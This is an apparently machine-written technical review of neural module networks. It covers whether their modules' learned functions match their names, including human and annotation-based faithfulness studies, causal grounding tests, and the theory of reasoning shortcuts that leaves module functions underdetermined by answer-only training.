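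A small amount of extra training corrected most of this. After training on 36 examples of each type, with answers but no programs, the Yi system reached 99% or more on six of the seven tests. It reached 51.2% on the "and" questions, because the right program was so improbable that the search usually didn't try it. When the researchers supplied the programs for those examples, the system scored 100%.

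### How finely to divide the work

The designer of a module network also has to decide how much each module should do. One module could handle all colours, with "red" as an input, or red could have its own module. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) compared networks with one module shared across all tasks, one module for each group of related tasks, and one module for each task. They gave every network the true layout so layout mistakes would not affect the comparison.

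They first used images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness. All the networks scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new combinations, networks with separate modules for groups such as colours and sizes did best, scoring about 15 points higher than some of the alternatives. The benefit was largest when the division began in the image encoder, the first part of the network, which most earlier systems had shared among all tasks. Ten times as much training data did not change the result, so a shortage of examples alone doesn't explain why more finely divided networks did worse.

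D'Amario and colleagues then gave Vector-NMN separate image encoders for eight groups of tasks and tested it on CoGenT, a version of CLEVR with restricted colours. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan; in the test, they swap colours. Accuracy on the swapped colours rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, but accuracy on familiar combinations fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. The gains were also uneven, with accuracy rising from 40% to 52% on questions about an object's shape but falling from 89% to 79% on questions asking whether two shapes were equal. The researchers chose the groups by hand, so this approach again relies on people for part of the structure.

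### Reading a learned layout

How much a learned layout reveals depends partly on how the system uses it. In Johnson and colleagues' system, the program determines how the network's modules are connected, so a reader can be sure which modules ran and in what order. The question can affect the answer only through the program, because there is no separate question encoder like the one in the 2015 system.

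In Stack-NMN, the layout that a reader sees is a simplification. It shows the module with the highest weight at each step, and after training without expert layouts that module had over 98% of the weight on average. But when Hu and colleagues removed the other modules at test time, accuracy fell to 90.0%, a drop of three or four points. The small weights had contributed to some of the right answers. (The researchers also asked people how clearly they could follow the steps.)

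Neither kind of layout establishes what the modules compute. Johnson and colleagues concluded from examples that their modules "do in fact perform their intended functions". Replacing a single module in a program, such as "left" with "right" or "and" with "or", greatly changed both the answer and the image regions that influenced it. This is good evidence that the modules do different things and that the differences matter in familiar programs. But the result for "or" in CLOSURE shows that modules of this design had not learned to join sets of objects in general.

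The restricted colours of CoGenT suggest how such a gap can arise. Johnson and colleagues point out that a network trained without red cubes need not learn that "red" refers to colour rather than shape. A module that responded to cylinders would often do just as well in training, and its name in the program would still be "red".

In one example from End-to-End Module Networks, a module's behavior differs more subtly from its name. The layout was sensible, but one "find" module gave weight to the word "right" as well as to "metallic red thing". Hu and colleagues suggest that "find" could concentrate on the left half of the image because the next module would look to the right of the object. If so, "find" was already doing part of the next module's work.

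## Do trained modules do what their names say?

Researchers who built module networks usually supported their claims about the modules with a few example images. When Hu and colleagues introduced Stack-NMN in 2018, they knew of no study that had tested whether such networks were interpretable in practice, so they ran one with human judges. Two years later, Subramanian and colleagues compared each module's output with what people expected from its name.

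### What people could tell from the steps

Hu and colleagues compared three networks on CLEVR: Stack-NMN trained with expert layouts, Stack-NMN trained without them, and MAC, whose steps are identical and unnamed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw which words and image regions each network attended to at each step. For Stack-NMN, they also saw the name of the module with the highest weight.

In one task, workers saw the steps and the final answer for 200 examples per network and rated the steps from 1 ("unclear") to 4 ("clear"). In the other, workers did not see the final answer and had to predict whether it was correct. Each network had answered 100 of the examples correctly and 100 incorrectly, so guessing would be right about half the time.

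| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN without expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% | 98.9% |

The network with expert layouts had the clearest steps, but the workers may have been guessing when they predicted its failures, because the interval for their accuracy includes 50%. The interval for MAC also includes 50%, though only just. The workers did better than chance only for the Stack-NMN trained without expert layouts.

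That still doesn't show that this network was more predictable than the others. The largest gap is 8 points, or 125 correct predictions against 109. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −1.6 to 17.6 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The clarity ratings differ much more, but MAC always took 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN's average, and a longer display may have been harder to follow.

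Hu and colleagues suspect that the network trained with expert layouts learned to imitate them, so it could produce an intuitive layout that did not reflect how it was solving the problem. Without expert layouts, training favours a layout only if it helps with the answer. If they are right, teaching the network to produce sensible steps made its explanations more convincing but less faithful. But the difference they are trying to explain may not be real, or it may have another cause. The network with expert layouts made only half as many mistakes, and those may have been harder to spot.

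Neither task checked the modules themselves. A worker who saw the attention fall on the wrong object could correctly predict a failure without learning whether "Find" or "Transform" had caused it.

### How to score a module

Subramanian and colleagues checked the modules of two networks, one for the pairs of photographs in NLVR2 and one for the passages in DROP. The photograph network used LXMERT, a general vision-language network, to compute features for 36 proposed boxes in each image. Its main learned modules were "find", "filter", "count", "with-relation" and "relocate". "With-relation" was meant to keep objects that have a given relation to others, and "relocate" was meant to move from an object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue. The remaining modules, such as "equal", followed fixed, hand-written rules.

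The researchers gave this network the gold program for every sentence, in both training and testing, and specified which words each module should use. Otherwise, a parsing error could look like a module error. If a parser wrote filter[black] for a sentence about brown dogs, even a perfect "filter" module would return the wrong dogs. Supplying the program also made the task easier, because the network had to learn only what the modules compute. The text network had its own parser, trained with programs for 4,000 questions, but it too received gold programs when the researchers scored its modules.

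Experts then annotated 536 NLVR2 examples. For each use of "find", "filter", "with-relation" and "relocate", they drew boxes around the objects that the module should return. For 215 DROP questions, annotators marked the stretches of text, or spans, that each module should select.

An annotator's box rarely coincides exactly with a proposed one, so the image score first has to decide which boxes correspond. It uses intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Two 10-by-10 boxes that are 2 units apart horizontally share 80 of 120 units, which gives 0.67. At 4 units apart they share 60 of 140, which gives 0.43. Boxes correspond if the value is above 0.5, and a module selects a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5. The score then combines two quantities:

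- Precision is the share of selected boxes that correspond to an annotated box.
- Recall is the share of annotated boxes for which the module selected a corresponding box.

F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a photograph shows a black dog, a brown dog and a sofa, and find[dogs] selects two overlapping boxes on the black dog and one on the sofa. Two of the three selected boxes are on a dog, so precision is 0.67. The module found one of the two dogs, so recall is 0.5. Together these give an F1 of 0.57.

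The text modules spread a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, so they need a different score. For the gold spans s₁ to s_N, it is:

I = −Σ log p(sᵢ), summing over the N spans

Here p(sᵢ) is the total probability that the module gives to the words in span i. The score is a form of cross-entropy, and lower is better. Suppose a passage mentions three field goals. The module find[field goals] gets its best possible score, 3 ln 3 or about 3.3, by giving each a third of the probability. If it gives 0.98 to the longest field goal and 0.01 to each of the others, the score is about 9.2. If it spreads the probability evenly over a 300-word passage and each span has three words, the score is about 13.8.

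The best possible score with N gold spans is N ln N, which is 0 only when there is a single span. This makes an average over many questions hard to interpret on its own.

### The photograph network's scores

With its most flexible "count" module, the photograph network answered 71.2% of the NLVR2 examples correctly, almost the same as the 71.7% LXMERT scored without modules. Its faithfulness F1 was 0.11. The highest attainable score was 0.89, because the detector did not propose a suitable box for every object.

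Wrong answers can't explain the low average score. The average includes examples that the network answered incorrectly, and one would expect some modules to fail on those. But if the network were as accurate on the annotated examples as it usually is, and every example it got wrong scored zero, the average for correct answers would still be only about 0.15.

The way of averaging matters more. Subramanian and colleagues used the method in the first row of this table for their main result and reported the others in an appendix:

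| Method | Overall F1 | Highest attainable | find | filter | with-relation | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Pool all the boxes | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Average over uses of a module | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Average over examples, with near misses not counted against precision | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

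(In the first row, the overall score is lower than every module's own score. It combines all the modules in an example before averaging, and not every module appears in every example.)

The overall score is far below the attainable maximum in every row. With the boxes pooled, about 7% of those the modules selected were correct, and the modules found 29% of the annotated boxes.

Averaging over uses of a module gives the highest score. This method treats each image in a pair separately, so it may include many images where the module correctly returned nothing. The ranking of the modules also depends on how the scores are combined. "Find" has the lowest score when the average is over examples and the highest when all the boxes are pooled, so these results don't establish which module was the least faithful.

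### The text network's scores

The text network scored 65.3 on DROP's answer F1, which measures how many words the predicted answer shares with the right one. The network's average cross-entropy was 11.2. It was high for "find" (13.7), "filter" (16.9) and the modules that find numbers and dates (13.0), and much lower for the modules that select the largest or smallest number (2.2) and for "relocate" (1.5).

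Part of this difference probably comes from the scale, because a module that selects a maximum usually has only one span to return. Even so, a module would score 2.2 on a single span by giving it a probability of only 0.11.

The 11.2 is weaker evidence than the photograph network's 0.11 because the best possible average is unknown. Comparing it with other networks' scores on the same questions is more informative. A version that also learned from the expected outputs of some modules scored much lower, so an average as high as 11.2 was avoidable on these questions.

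### How the modules went wrong

In some cases, one module also did another's job. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of "All the dogs are black", paired with a photograph of two dogs, only one of them black. The "find" module missed the other dog, apparently because it was already applying "black", which was the job of "filter". The network correctly answered "false". But if "find" had returned only the black dog and every other module had worked as named, the network would have counted one dog and one black dog and answered "true". So at least one other module must also have failed to work as named.

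The text network made a similar mistake with field goals. To answer "What was the longest field goal?", "find" should return all the field goals, and the next module should select the longest. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that "find" often returned only the longest one. The answer was still right, but the next module had nothing to do.

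A later module can also do an earlier one's work. The flexible "count" module multiplies each box's features by the probability the previous module gave that box, then passes the sum through a small network. Because the features describe what is in the box, "count" can learn to recognise objects as well as count them. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but "count" still returned the correct number, three. Although the program and the answer both looked correct, inspecting the boxes would not have shown how the network got that answer.

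Sometimes a module responded to words that belonged to another step. In one photograph containing llamas, find[llamas] selected none of them. Subramanian and colleagues think the word "eating" elsewhere in the sentence affected the module, so it was in effect searching for llamas that were eating.

These failures undermine one of the main practical arguments for module networks, that an engineer can trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it. Suppose find[dogs] misses a brown dog. The module may have failed to recognise the dog, or it may have recognised it and excluded it because it was brown. The map looks the same in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from it whether to improve recognition or the division of work between the modules.

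### What happened when another question needed the same module

If a module has taken on another module's job, it should fail on new questions that need it to do only its own. Gupta and colleagues found evidence of this in DROP. The question "How many field goals were scored?" uses the same "find" module as the question about the longest field goal, but it needs the module to find every field goal. On a subset containing only questions about maximums, minimums and counts, their standard network scored 82.1 on the maximum and minimum questions but 36.2 on the count questions.

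When training encouraged "find" to return the same thing for all three types of question, the score on counts rose substantially, while the score on maximums and minimums changed little. This suggests that the module's behaviour caused much of the difficulty with counting, though counting may also be harder for other reasons.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the cross-entropy measurement with the 2020 annotations. The pattern was similar, with 14.3 for "find", 21.0 for "filter" and 1.4 for the maximum and minimum modules. Their overall figure of 46.3 is larger than any single module's average, so it must combine the modules differently and is not comparable with 11.2. The two studies had several researchers and most of their networks' modules in common, so this is a useful check but not an independent replication.

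### A network whose modules mostly passed

A year before the study of NLVR2 and DROP, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *CLEVR-Ref+*. They described their results as the first direct, quantitative proof that neural modules behave as intended.

They used CLEVR's computer-rendered scenes but replaced the questions with descriptions, such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere". The network had to mark the pixels of the matching objects. Its modules had the same generic design as Johnson and colleagues' modules, which produce outputs too large to view as a picture. At the end of each program, a "Segment" module turned the last output into a mask, a map of the selected pixels.

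Every module's output had the same format, so Liu and colleagues could attach the trained "Segment" module to any intermediate step and compare the resulting mask with the correct one. They needed no human annotators because the computer that generated the scenes could also compute the correct mask for every step. With gold programs, the final masks had an average intersection over union of 0.816, and the masks for most intermediate steps were also good.

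The exception was "Unique", which should pass on the object selected by the previous module. The average intersection over union fell by 0.66 after this module. The masks most often marked roughly everything except the right object, though not consistently. After the next module, the masks were good again. Liu and colleagues suggest that "Unique" had learned to prepare the input for the next module.

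This makes a low score harder to interpret. The output of "Unique" must still have contained the information about the right object, because the next module used it, but "Segment" could not extract it. A module can therefore fail a comparison with its name and still pass on everything the next step needs, but the name misleads the reader of the program whether or not the module passes that information on.

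Liu and colleagues also tried 10,000 descriptions that matched nothing in the scene, such as one of a red sphere when there were no spheres. The network returned an empty mask just over a quarter of the time, and marked eight pixels or fewer (including the empty masks) just over a third of the time. They count these results as further evidence that the modules worked. This is a real ability, since every training description had matched at least one object, but the network still marked more than eight pixels almost two thirds of the time.

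*Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, a 2021 review, discusses this result alongside the one from NLVR2 and DROP. The results are compatible because the networks faced very different tasks. CLEVR-Ref+ has simple objects in a few colours and shapes. Its training masks contain far more information than "true" or "false", and they represent sets of objects, as the intermediate results do. These differences all favour faithful modules, and no experiment separated their effects. The good masks also came from familiar kinds of program. On ordinary CLEVR questions, modules of this design often failed when Bahdanau and colleagues connected them in new ways.

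### Limits of the measurement

The scores from NLVR2 partly measure how hard the objects are to recognise. In an error analysis that seems to concern their improved network, Subramanian and colleagues report an average score of 0.71 for find[dogs]. Rarer objects scored much lower:

| Object | Average score |
|---|---|
| dogs | 0.71 |
| barbell | 0.29 |
| roll of toilet paper | 0.22 |
| safety pin | 0.05 |

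A missed safety pin lowers the score, but it doesn't mean that "find" has taken on another module's job.

Small objects score lower because the same error in a box's position reduces its overlap with the object more. If a box is off by 4 units horizontally, the intersection over union is 0.82 for an object 40 units wide but only 0.43 for one 10 units wide. The objects for "relocate" covered 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for "find" and "filter". Water, grass and ground are also hard to enclose in a box. But the highest attainable score for "relocate" was 0.75 and the network scored 0.27, so the detector's boxes explain only part of the shortfall.

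The gold programs were also imperfect, because the researchers generated them automatically from crowd workers' breakdowns of the sentences. For "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended", the program included an unnecessary "with-relation" step. Programs like this may train a module to do something odd, which would then be partly due to how the program was written.

The small samples matter less for the main result than for the scores of individual objects. Each example's F1 is between 0 and 1, so with 536 examples the 95% margin of error on the average is at most about 0.04, far smaller than the gap between 0.11 and 0.89. But a rare object such as a safety pin may have appeared in only a few examples, so its score is much less certain.

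The most important limit is that the researchers compared each module's output with people's expectations but did not change the output to see whether the answer changed. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the output determined the answer. The "find" module could mark every dog correctly while "count" used the features of the boxes instead of the marks. Conversely, a "find" module that marked everything except the dogs would score close to zero, even if the next module corrected for this by reversing the marks.

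### Tests that change something

In a causal test, researchers change something and check whether the answer changes. Johnson and colleagues ran one such test by swapping modules, but only on a few example programs.

In *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks*, Pahuja, Fu and colleagues (2019) modified Stack-NMN so that training also chose the arithmetic inside its modules. They then estimated each module's influence using integrated gradients, the method Mudrakarta and colleagues had applied to Neural Programmer. One of the two modules that help produce the answer had roughly 10 to 100 times as much influence as most of the modules that produce attention maps. Pahuja and colleagues attribute this to its position, since the answer modules carry information from step to step and feed the final layer. The influence estimates don't show what each module does, though, and these modules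 had no assigned jobs to check.

In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) ran a larger test in which they changed the image. They used GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs that lists the objects relevant to most questions. They ran each question three times: with all the detected objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only irrelevant ones. They counted an answer, correct or not, as properly grounded if it stayed the same with only the relevant objects and changed with only the irrelevant ones.

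The last column of this table is calculated from their results:

| System | Design | Accuracy | Answers properly grounded | Right answers properly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | no named modules | 60.2% | 22.6% | 26% |
| MCAN | no named modules | 66.2% | 26.4% | 31% |
| MMN | modular | 68.5% | 28.2% | 32% |
| DFOL | neural and symbolic | 55.8% | 30.2% | 35% |
| VLR | modular and symbolic | 57.3% | 36.2% | 43% |

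The systems with explicit steps did slightly better. MMN beat MCAN by less than two points, even though its training included an extra objective for finding the right objects. VLR, an earlier system by Reich and colleagues, had a clearer lead, but its designers had prioritized grounding over accuracy. Named steps weren't necessary for a good result. UpDn, a network without them, rose from 25.4% to 32.6% when its training also targeted the relevant objects, passing MMN and DFOL.

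These figures probably underestimate how often the systems relied on the right objects, because the test is strict. Suppose a system uses the bear in an image to answer "brown". If it also guesses "brown" when the bear is removed, the answer fails the test, even though the system used the bear the first time. With only irrelevant objects, MMN still answered 43.9% of the questions correctly. Reich and colleagues also point out that the lists of relevant objects can be incomplete. If a question asks about the colour of a team's shirt and the list includes only one player, the "irrelevant" objects may include a teammate in the same shirt.

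Above all, this test changes the input to the whole network, so it can't determine which module did what. In the black dog example, the network could still have depended on exactly the right objects even though "find" did part of the work of "filter".

Research on networks with unnamed modules gives another reason not to infer a module's function from a network's structure. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) divided networks into modules and found that they specialised in particular subtasks only when the separation between them was extreme. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites work in which modules did not specialise well when trained on the final task alone.

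A more direct test would change the output of a single step. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes such a test for language models. The model writes an intermediate result, such as a list of scores for a student's answer, and then a decision based on it. In each task, a fixed rule, such as adding up the scores, determines the right decision. The researchers correct errors in the intermediate result, or deliberately alter it, and check whether the model's decision changes as the rule requires.

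The same idea works for a module network counting dogs. An experimenter could add a third dog's box to the map that "find" returns and change nothing else. If the map determines the count, the count should rise from 2 to 3. If the count stays at 2, the "count" module is not simply counting what "find" returned, even if the original map matched the annotators' boxes perfectly.

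## Why does training on answers leave a module's function open?

A photograph shows three dogs, two black and one brown. The question is "How many dogs are black?" and its program is:

count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

If "find" returns all three dogs, "filter" removes the brown one and "count" returns 2. "Count" also returns 2 if "find" returns only the black dogs, because "filter" then has nothing to remove. "Filter" and "count" work as named in both cases. The answer is right both times, so this example gives the same training loss for both versions of "find". The function of "find" is underdetermined, meaning that more than one version fits the training data.

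Other divisions of labour fit too. "Find" could return everything in the picture if "filter" then picked out the black dogs. Subramanian and colleagues note that the right count gives only "minimal feedback" to the modules below it. To see how little, suppose that "count" simply adds up the probabilities p of the boxes, and that the loss is the squared error (Σp − 2)². Its derivative with respect to the probability of any one box is:

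2(Σp − 2)

If the total is 3, training pushes down equally on every box, including those around the brown dog, the black dogs and the sofa. Information about which box was wrong has to come from other examples.

"How many dogs are there?" is such an example. Its program is count(find[dogs]), with no "filter" to hide behind. This table assumes that "filter" and "count" work as named:

| What find[dogs] returns | "How many dogs are black?" | "How many dogs are there?" |
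|---|---|---|
| all the dogs | 2 | 3 |
| only the black dogs | 2 | 2 (wrong) |
| only the black dogs if the question contains "black", otherwise all the dogs | 2 | 3 |

The new question rules out the module that always returns black dogs, but not the one in the last row, which changes its behaviour with the question. The networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested could learn such a module. Their text encoder computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "dogs" can carry information about "black". The word "eating" could have affected find[llamas] in the same way.

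So a second question helps determine the module's function only if the module has to do the same thing in both questions, and DROP's questions about field goals did not ensure that.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Research on neuro-symbolic learning, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, provides a formal account of this problem. It mostly deals with systems in which a neural network, called the concept extractor, turns the input into named concepts, and fixed rules compute a label from them. Training usually supplies only the labels.

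*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians will still stop whenever it should. Training on every combination of lights and pedestrians wouldn't correct the mistake, because swapping the two concepts doesn't change the answer to an "or" rule. The mistake would show if the same network were given the rules for an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency. In an emergency, the network would drive on with pedestrians in the road.

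van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, define the problem compactly. Let g be the true concept values of an input, α(g) the values that the network predicts, and β the rules that turn concepts into a label. The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity and:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

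In the dog example, g is the set of all three dogs and α(g) is the set of the two black ones. β filters the set and counts what remains, so it gives 2 in both cases. A spurious program is itself wrong, whereas a reasoning shortcut occurs in a correct program whose parts mean something other than their names.

A network can also satisfy an if-then rule by never meeting its condition. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier that gets no labelled 6s. Instead, it gets the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. The classifier can satisfy this rule without learning what a 6 looks like, by never classifying a rotated image as a 9.

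### Two digits under XOR and AND

The definition is easiest to apply when there are few enough mappings to list. Suppose each input is a pair of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the same extractor reads each digit separately. It can map the true digits to predicted ones in only four ways. The table shows the resulting labels for the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order. XOR returns 1 if the digits differ, and AND returns 1 if both are 1.

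| Mapping | Labels under XOR | Labels under AND |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Identity (0 → 0, 1 → 1) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Swap (0 → 1, 1 → 0) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Always 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Under XOR, the identity and the swap both give the correct label every time, so no amount of labelled data can distinguish them. Under AND, only the identity gives the correct label every time. But if the training set had no pair of 1s, every AND label would be 0, and a module that always outputs 0 would also fit.

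van Krieken and colleagues trained a network on the XOR task 20 times. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, and 11 of them learned the swap, about what one would expect from tossing a coin.

The runs that learned the swap were also highly confident in it. If a network that predicts the two digits independently gave each a 0.5 probability of being a 1, to reflect uncertainty about which reading is correct, each of the four pairs would have a probability of 0.25 and each XOR label a probability of 0.5. Such a network can predict the label reliably only by giving high probability to one reading of the digits, so high confidence, like high accuracy, doesn't show whether it learned the shortcut.

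There are many more solutions if the extractor can see both digits at once. It can then map each of the four pairs to any of the four pairs, which makes 4⁴ = 256 mappings. A mapping fits if it sends every pair to a pair with the same label. Each XOR label belongs to two pairs, so Marconato and colleagues count 2² × 2² = 16 mappings that fit, 15 of them shortcuts. The same method gives more for AND, 3³ × 1 = 27, because three pairs have the label 0 and one has the label 1.

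The AND labels were therefore enough to identify the digits only because the extractor had to read each one without seeing the other. Two separate extractors, each seeing one digit, would work as well as a shared one. An extractor that sees both can read a 1 as a 0 whenever the other digit is a 0 and still get every AND label right. The same freedom allows the "find" module to return black dogs only when the question mentions "black".

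### When the labels determine the concepts

Marconato and colleagues present a simple condition from a 2023 paper by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth. It applies when one extractor reads each of k items separately. The rules must give a different label to each case in which all k items are the same:

β(c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′

XOR fails because 00 and 11 both have the label 0. AND passes because 00 has the label 0 and 11 has the label 1. Adding two digits also passes, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums.

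An extractor that reads the digit c as a(c) turns the pair (c, c) into (a(c), a(c)). The label has to stay the same, and no other pair of identical digits has that label, so a(c) must be c.

This argument works only if the training data contain pairs of identical digits. Suppose the data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. An extractor that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading of each digit. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 determines the reading of 5, which determines 4 and 3, and 3 then determines 2.

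The condition also gives a bound for networks that are nearly but not perfectly accurate. As label error falls towards zero, concept error is at most on the order of:

(label error)^(1/k)

With two digits, a hundredfold cut in label errors lowers this bound only tenfold. Roughly speaking, a misread digit is certain to produce a wrong label only when all k digits are misread in the same way, which is much rarer than a single misreading. High accuracy on answers is therefore weaker evidence about the concepts when each answer depends on many of them.

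Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the training data as a set of equations and ask whether the intended reading is their only solution. The letters in this table stand for kinds of image, such as pictures of a 2, and each kind must get a different value:

| Equations | Possible values | Are all the letters linked? | Solutions |
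|---|---|---|---|
| a + d = 3, b + c = 3 | 0 to 3 | no | 8 |
| b = a + 1, c = b + 1, where 2 + 1 wraps round to 0 | 0 to 2 | yes | 3 |
| a + a = 0, a + b = 1, c + d = 5, c + e = 6 | 0 to 4 | no | 1 |

In the top row, a can have any of four values, and each choice fixes d. The remaining two values can go to b and c in either order, giving eight solutions. Because no equation links the two pairs, information about one pair may leave the other undetermined. Giving the network the value b = 1 fixes c, but a and d can still be swapped.

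In the middle row, the equations link all the letters, but adding 1 to every value, with 2 wrapping round to 0, turns one solution into another. No swap of two values does this, so a check for swaps alone would miss the symmetry.

The equations in the bottom row are unlinked but still have only one solution, because they are strict enough to fix each group separately. The solution is no longer unique if two kinds of image may share a value. An extractor could then read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and still get both 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 right. Unlinked equations are a warning sign, but they don't always allow shortcuts, and shortcuts can also occur without them. Takemura and colleagues say that finding a full set of sufficient conditions for a unique solution is still an open problem.

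Questions about pictures work somewhat like these equations, linked by the modules they share. Andreas and colleagues expected that the contexts a module appears in would be enough to make it specialise. This amounts to assuming that the training questions have only one solution. That assumption fails when a noun always occurs next to the same adjective.

### Which solution does training reach?

Counting the solutions a network could learn doesn't show which one it will learn, since training might tend to find the intended function even if it is one of many. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied this question mathematically in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*. They stress that the design of a module network guarantees that its modules can be combined, but not that each will specialise in a useful part of the task.

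In the basic task, every object has features such as size, shape and colour, and a unique position code. Some of the required outputs depend only on the features. A network can compute these outputs from the features, which also works for new objects, or look them up from the position code, which works only for objects it has seen. With three two-valued features there are eight objects. A network that learned from the features alone would need three suitably different examples, and four random ones would be enough 91% of the time, but a network that also relies on position needs all eight.

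Jarvis and colleagues proved that an ordinary linear network trained by gradient descent always ends up with a mixture. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the network must output a feature b, which is 1 or −1. It can give the feature a weight of w and let the position codes supply the rest, (1 − w)b. Any value of w fits the data. Starting from zero, gradient descent on a network without hidden layers reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which for eight objects and position codes of strength 1 is:

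w² + 8(1 − w)²

The minimum is at w = 8/9. One ninth of the output comes from the position code, even though the feature alone would have been enough.

Next they divided the network into separate pathways. Giving each kind of output its own pathway helped only partly, because the pathway for the feature-based outputs still received the position codes. That pathway used the features alone only when the division separated both inputs and outputs perfectly.

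They also tested a non-linear network on images of three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to name each digit and also classify the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of 1,000 unrelated categories. When the two tasks shared layers, the network was worse at naming digits in new images. With separate layers for each task, its digit-naming error was close to zero in both training and testing.

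These pathways work side by side, and each has its own training labels. A "find" module in a question-answering network usually has neither advantage, since its output goes to another module and only the final answer has a label. In that setting, Jarvis and colleagues suggest, a "red" module may come to rely on a Ferrari logo if many training pictures of red things contain one, and then look for car-like features when the question is about a red ball. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it fits their results, in which the trained networks used whatever correlated with the right output.

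Dividing up a network's weights isn't enough by itself to give each part a clear function, either. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing the weights into separate clusters reduced accuracy and still didn't give the clusters meaningful roles.

### From fixed rules to learned modules

The theory of reasoning shortcuts assumes that concepts have discrete values, that each input has exactly one correct set of values, and that the rules that turn those values into a label are fixed and correct. Neural module networks don't meet these assumptions. Takemura and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that learn their representations end to end, without stated constraints.

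A module network may also learn its later modules, which can bring back shortcuts that fixed rules had ruled out. With AND as a fixed rule, only the identity mapping fitted the labels. If the last module is learned too, the extractor can swap 0 and 1, and the last module can learn to return 1 only when both of its inputs are 0. Every label is then right, but neither module does what it is named for. The "Unique" module in CLEVR-Ref+ may be a real case, since the next module could use its output even though that output didn't match its name.

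Continuous values create more ways to reach the right answer. If "count" adds up probabilities, it returns 2 when "filter" gives each of the three dogs a probability of 2/3, without identifying which dogs are black. Subramanian and colleagues point out that 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object. Takemura and Inoue make the same point about logical constraints, which a system can satisfy with partial truth values without committing to a particular concept.

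How serious this is depends on how the later module treats uncertainty. Suppose "count" instead calculated the probability that exactly two dogs are black, treating the dogs as independent. If each of the three dogs has a 2/3 probability of being black, the result is only 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3), or about 0.44. Probabilities of 1, 1 and 0 would raise it to 1, so training would favour definitely selecting two dogs, though not necessarily the right two.

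The main guarantee from Marconato and colleagues is that if no discrete shortcut fits the training data, any system that predicts the labels perfectly has also learned the right concepts. It assumes that a mixture of concept values that lead to different labels never does as well as a definite choice. Simple addition violates this assumption, because a map halfway between one dog and three dogs gives a count of exactly two.

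The negative results therefore apply to module networks more readily than the guarantees do. If a network can learn the version of "find" that returns only black dogs, it can still learn it when its modules are made more flexible. But a proof that fixed rules leave only one solution may not hold for a network that can also change the rules, pass on fractions or send extra image features to "count". Marconato and colleagues note that researchers have found reasoning shortcuts in SATNet, which does all its perception and reasoning with continuous vectors, but they say that extending the theory to such systems will take more work.

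## What keeps modules to their roles, and at what cost?

If several versions of "find" fit the training answers, a designer who wants one of them has to rule out the others. Researchers have tried building the network so that it can't compute the unwanted versions, and adding a training signal that penalizes them. Most of these methods lower accuracy somewhat, need extra labels, or limit which questions the system can answer.

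### A simpler counting module

Subramanian and colleagues tested a photograph network in which the "count" module could do other modules' work because it received the image features of the boxes. They compared this module, called Layer-count, with two versions that receive no image features.

Sum-count adds up the probabilities that the previous module gave the boxes. It has no weights, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing the modules before it. But it counts poorly, because the detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for one dog and Sum-count counts every box that "find" selects.

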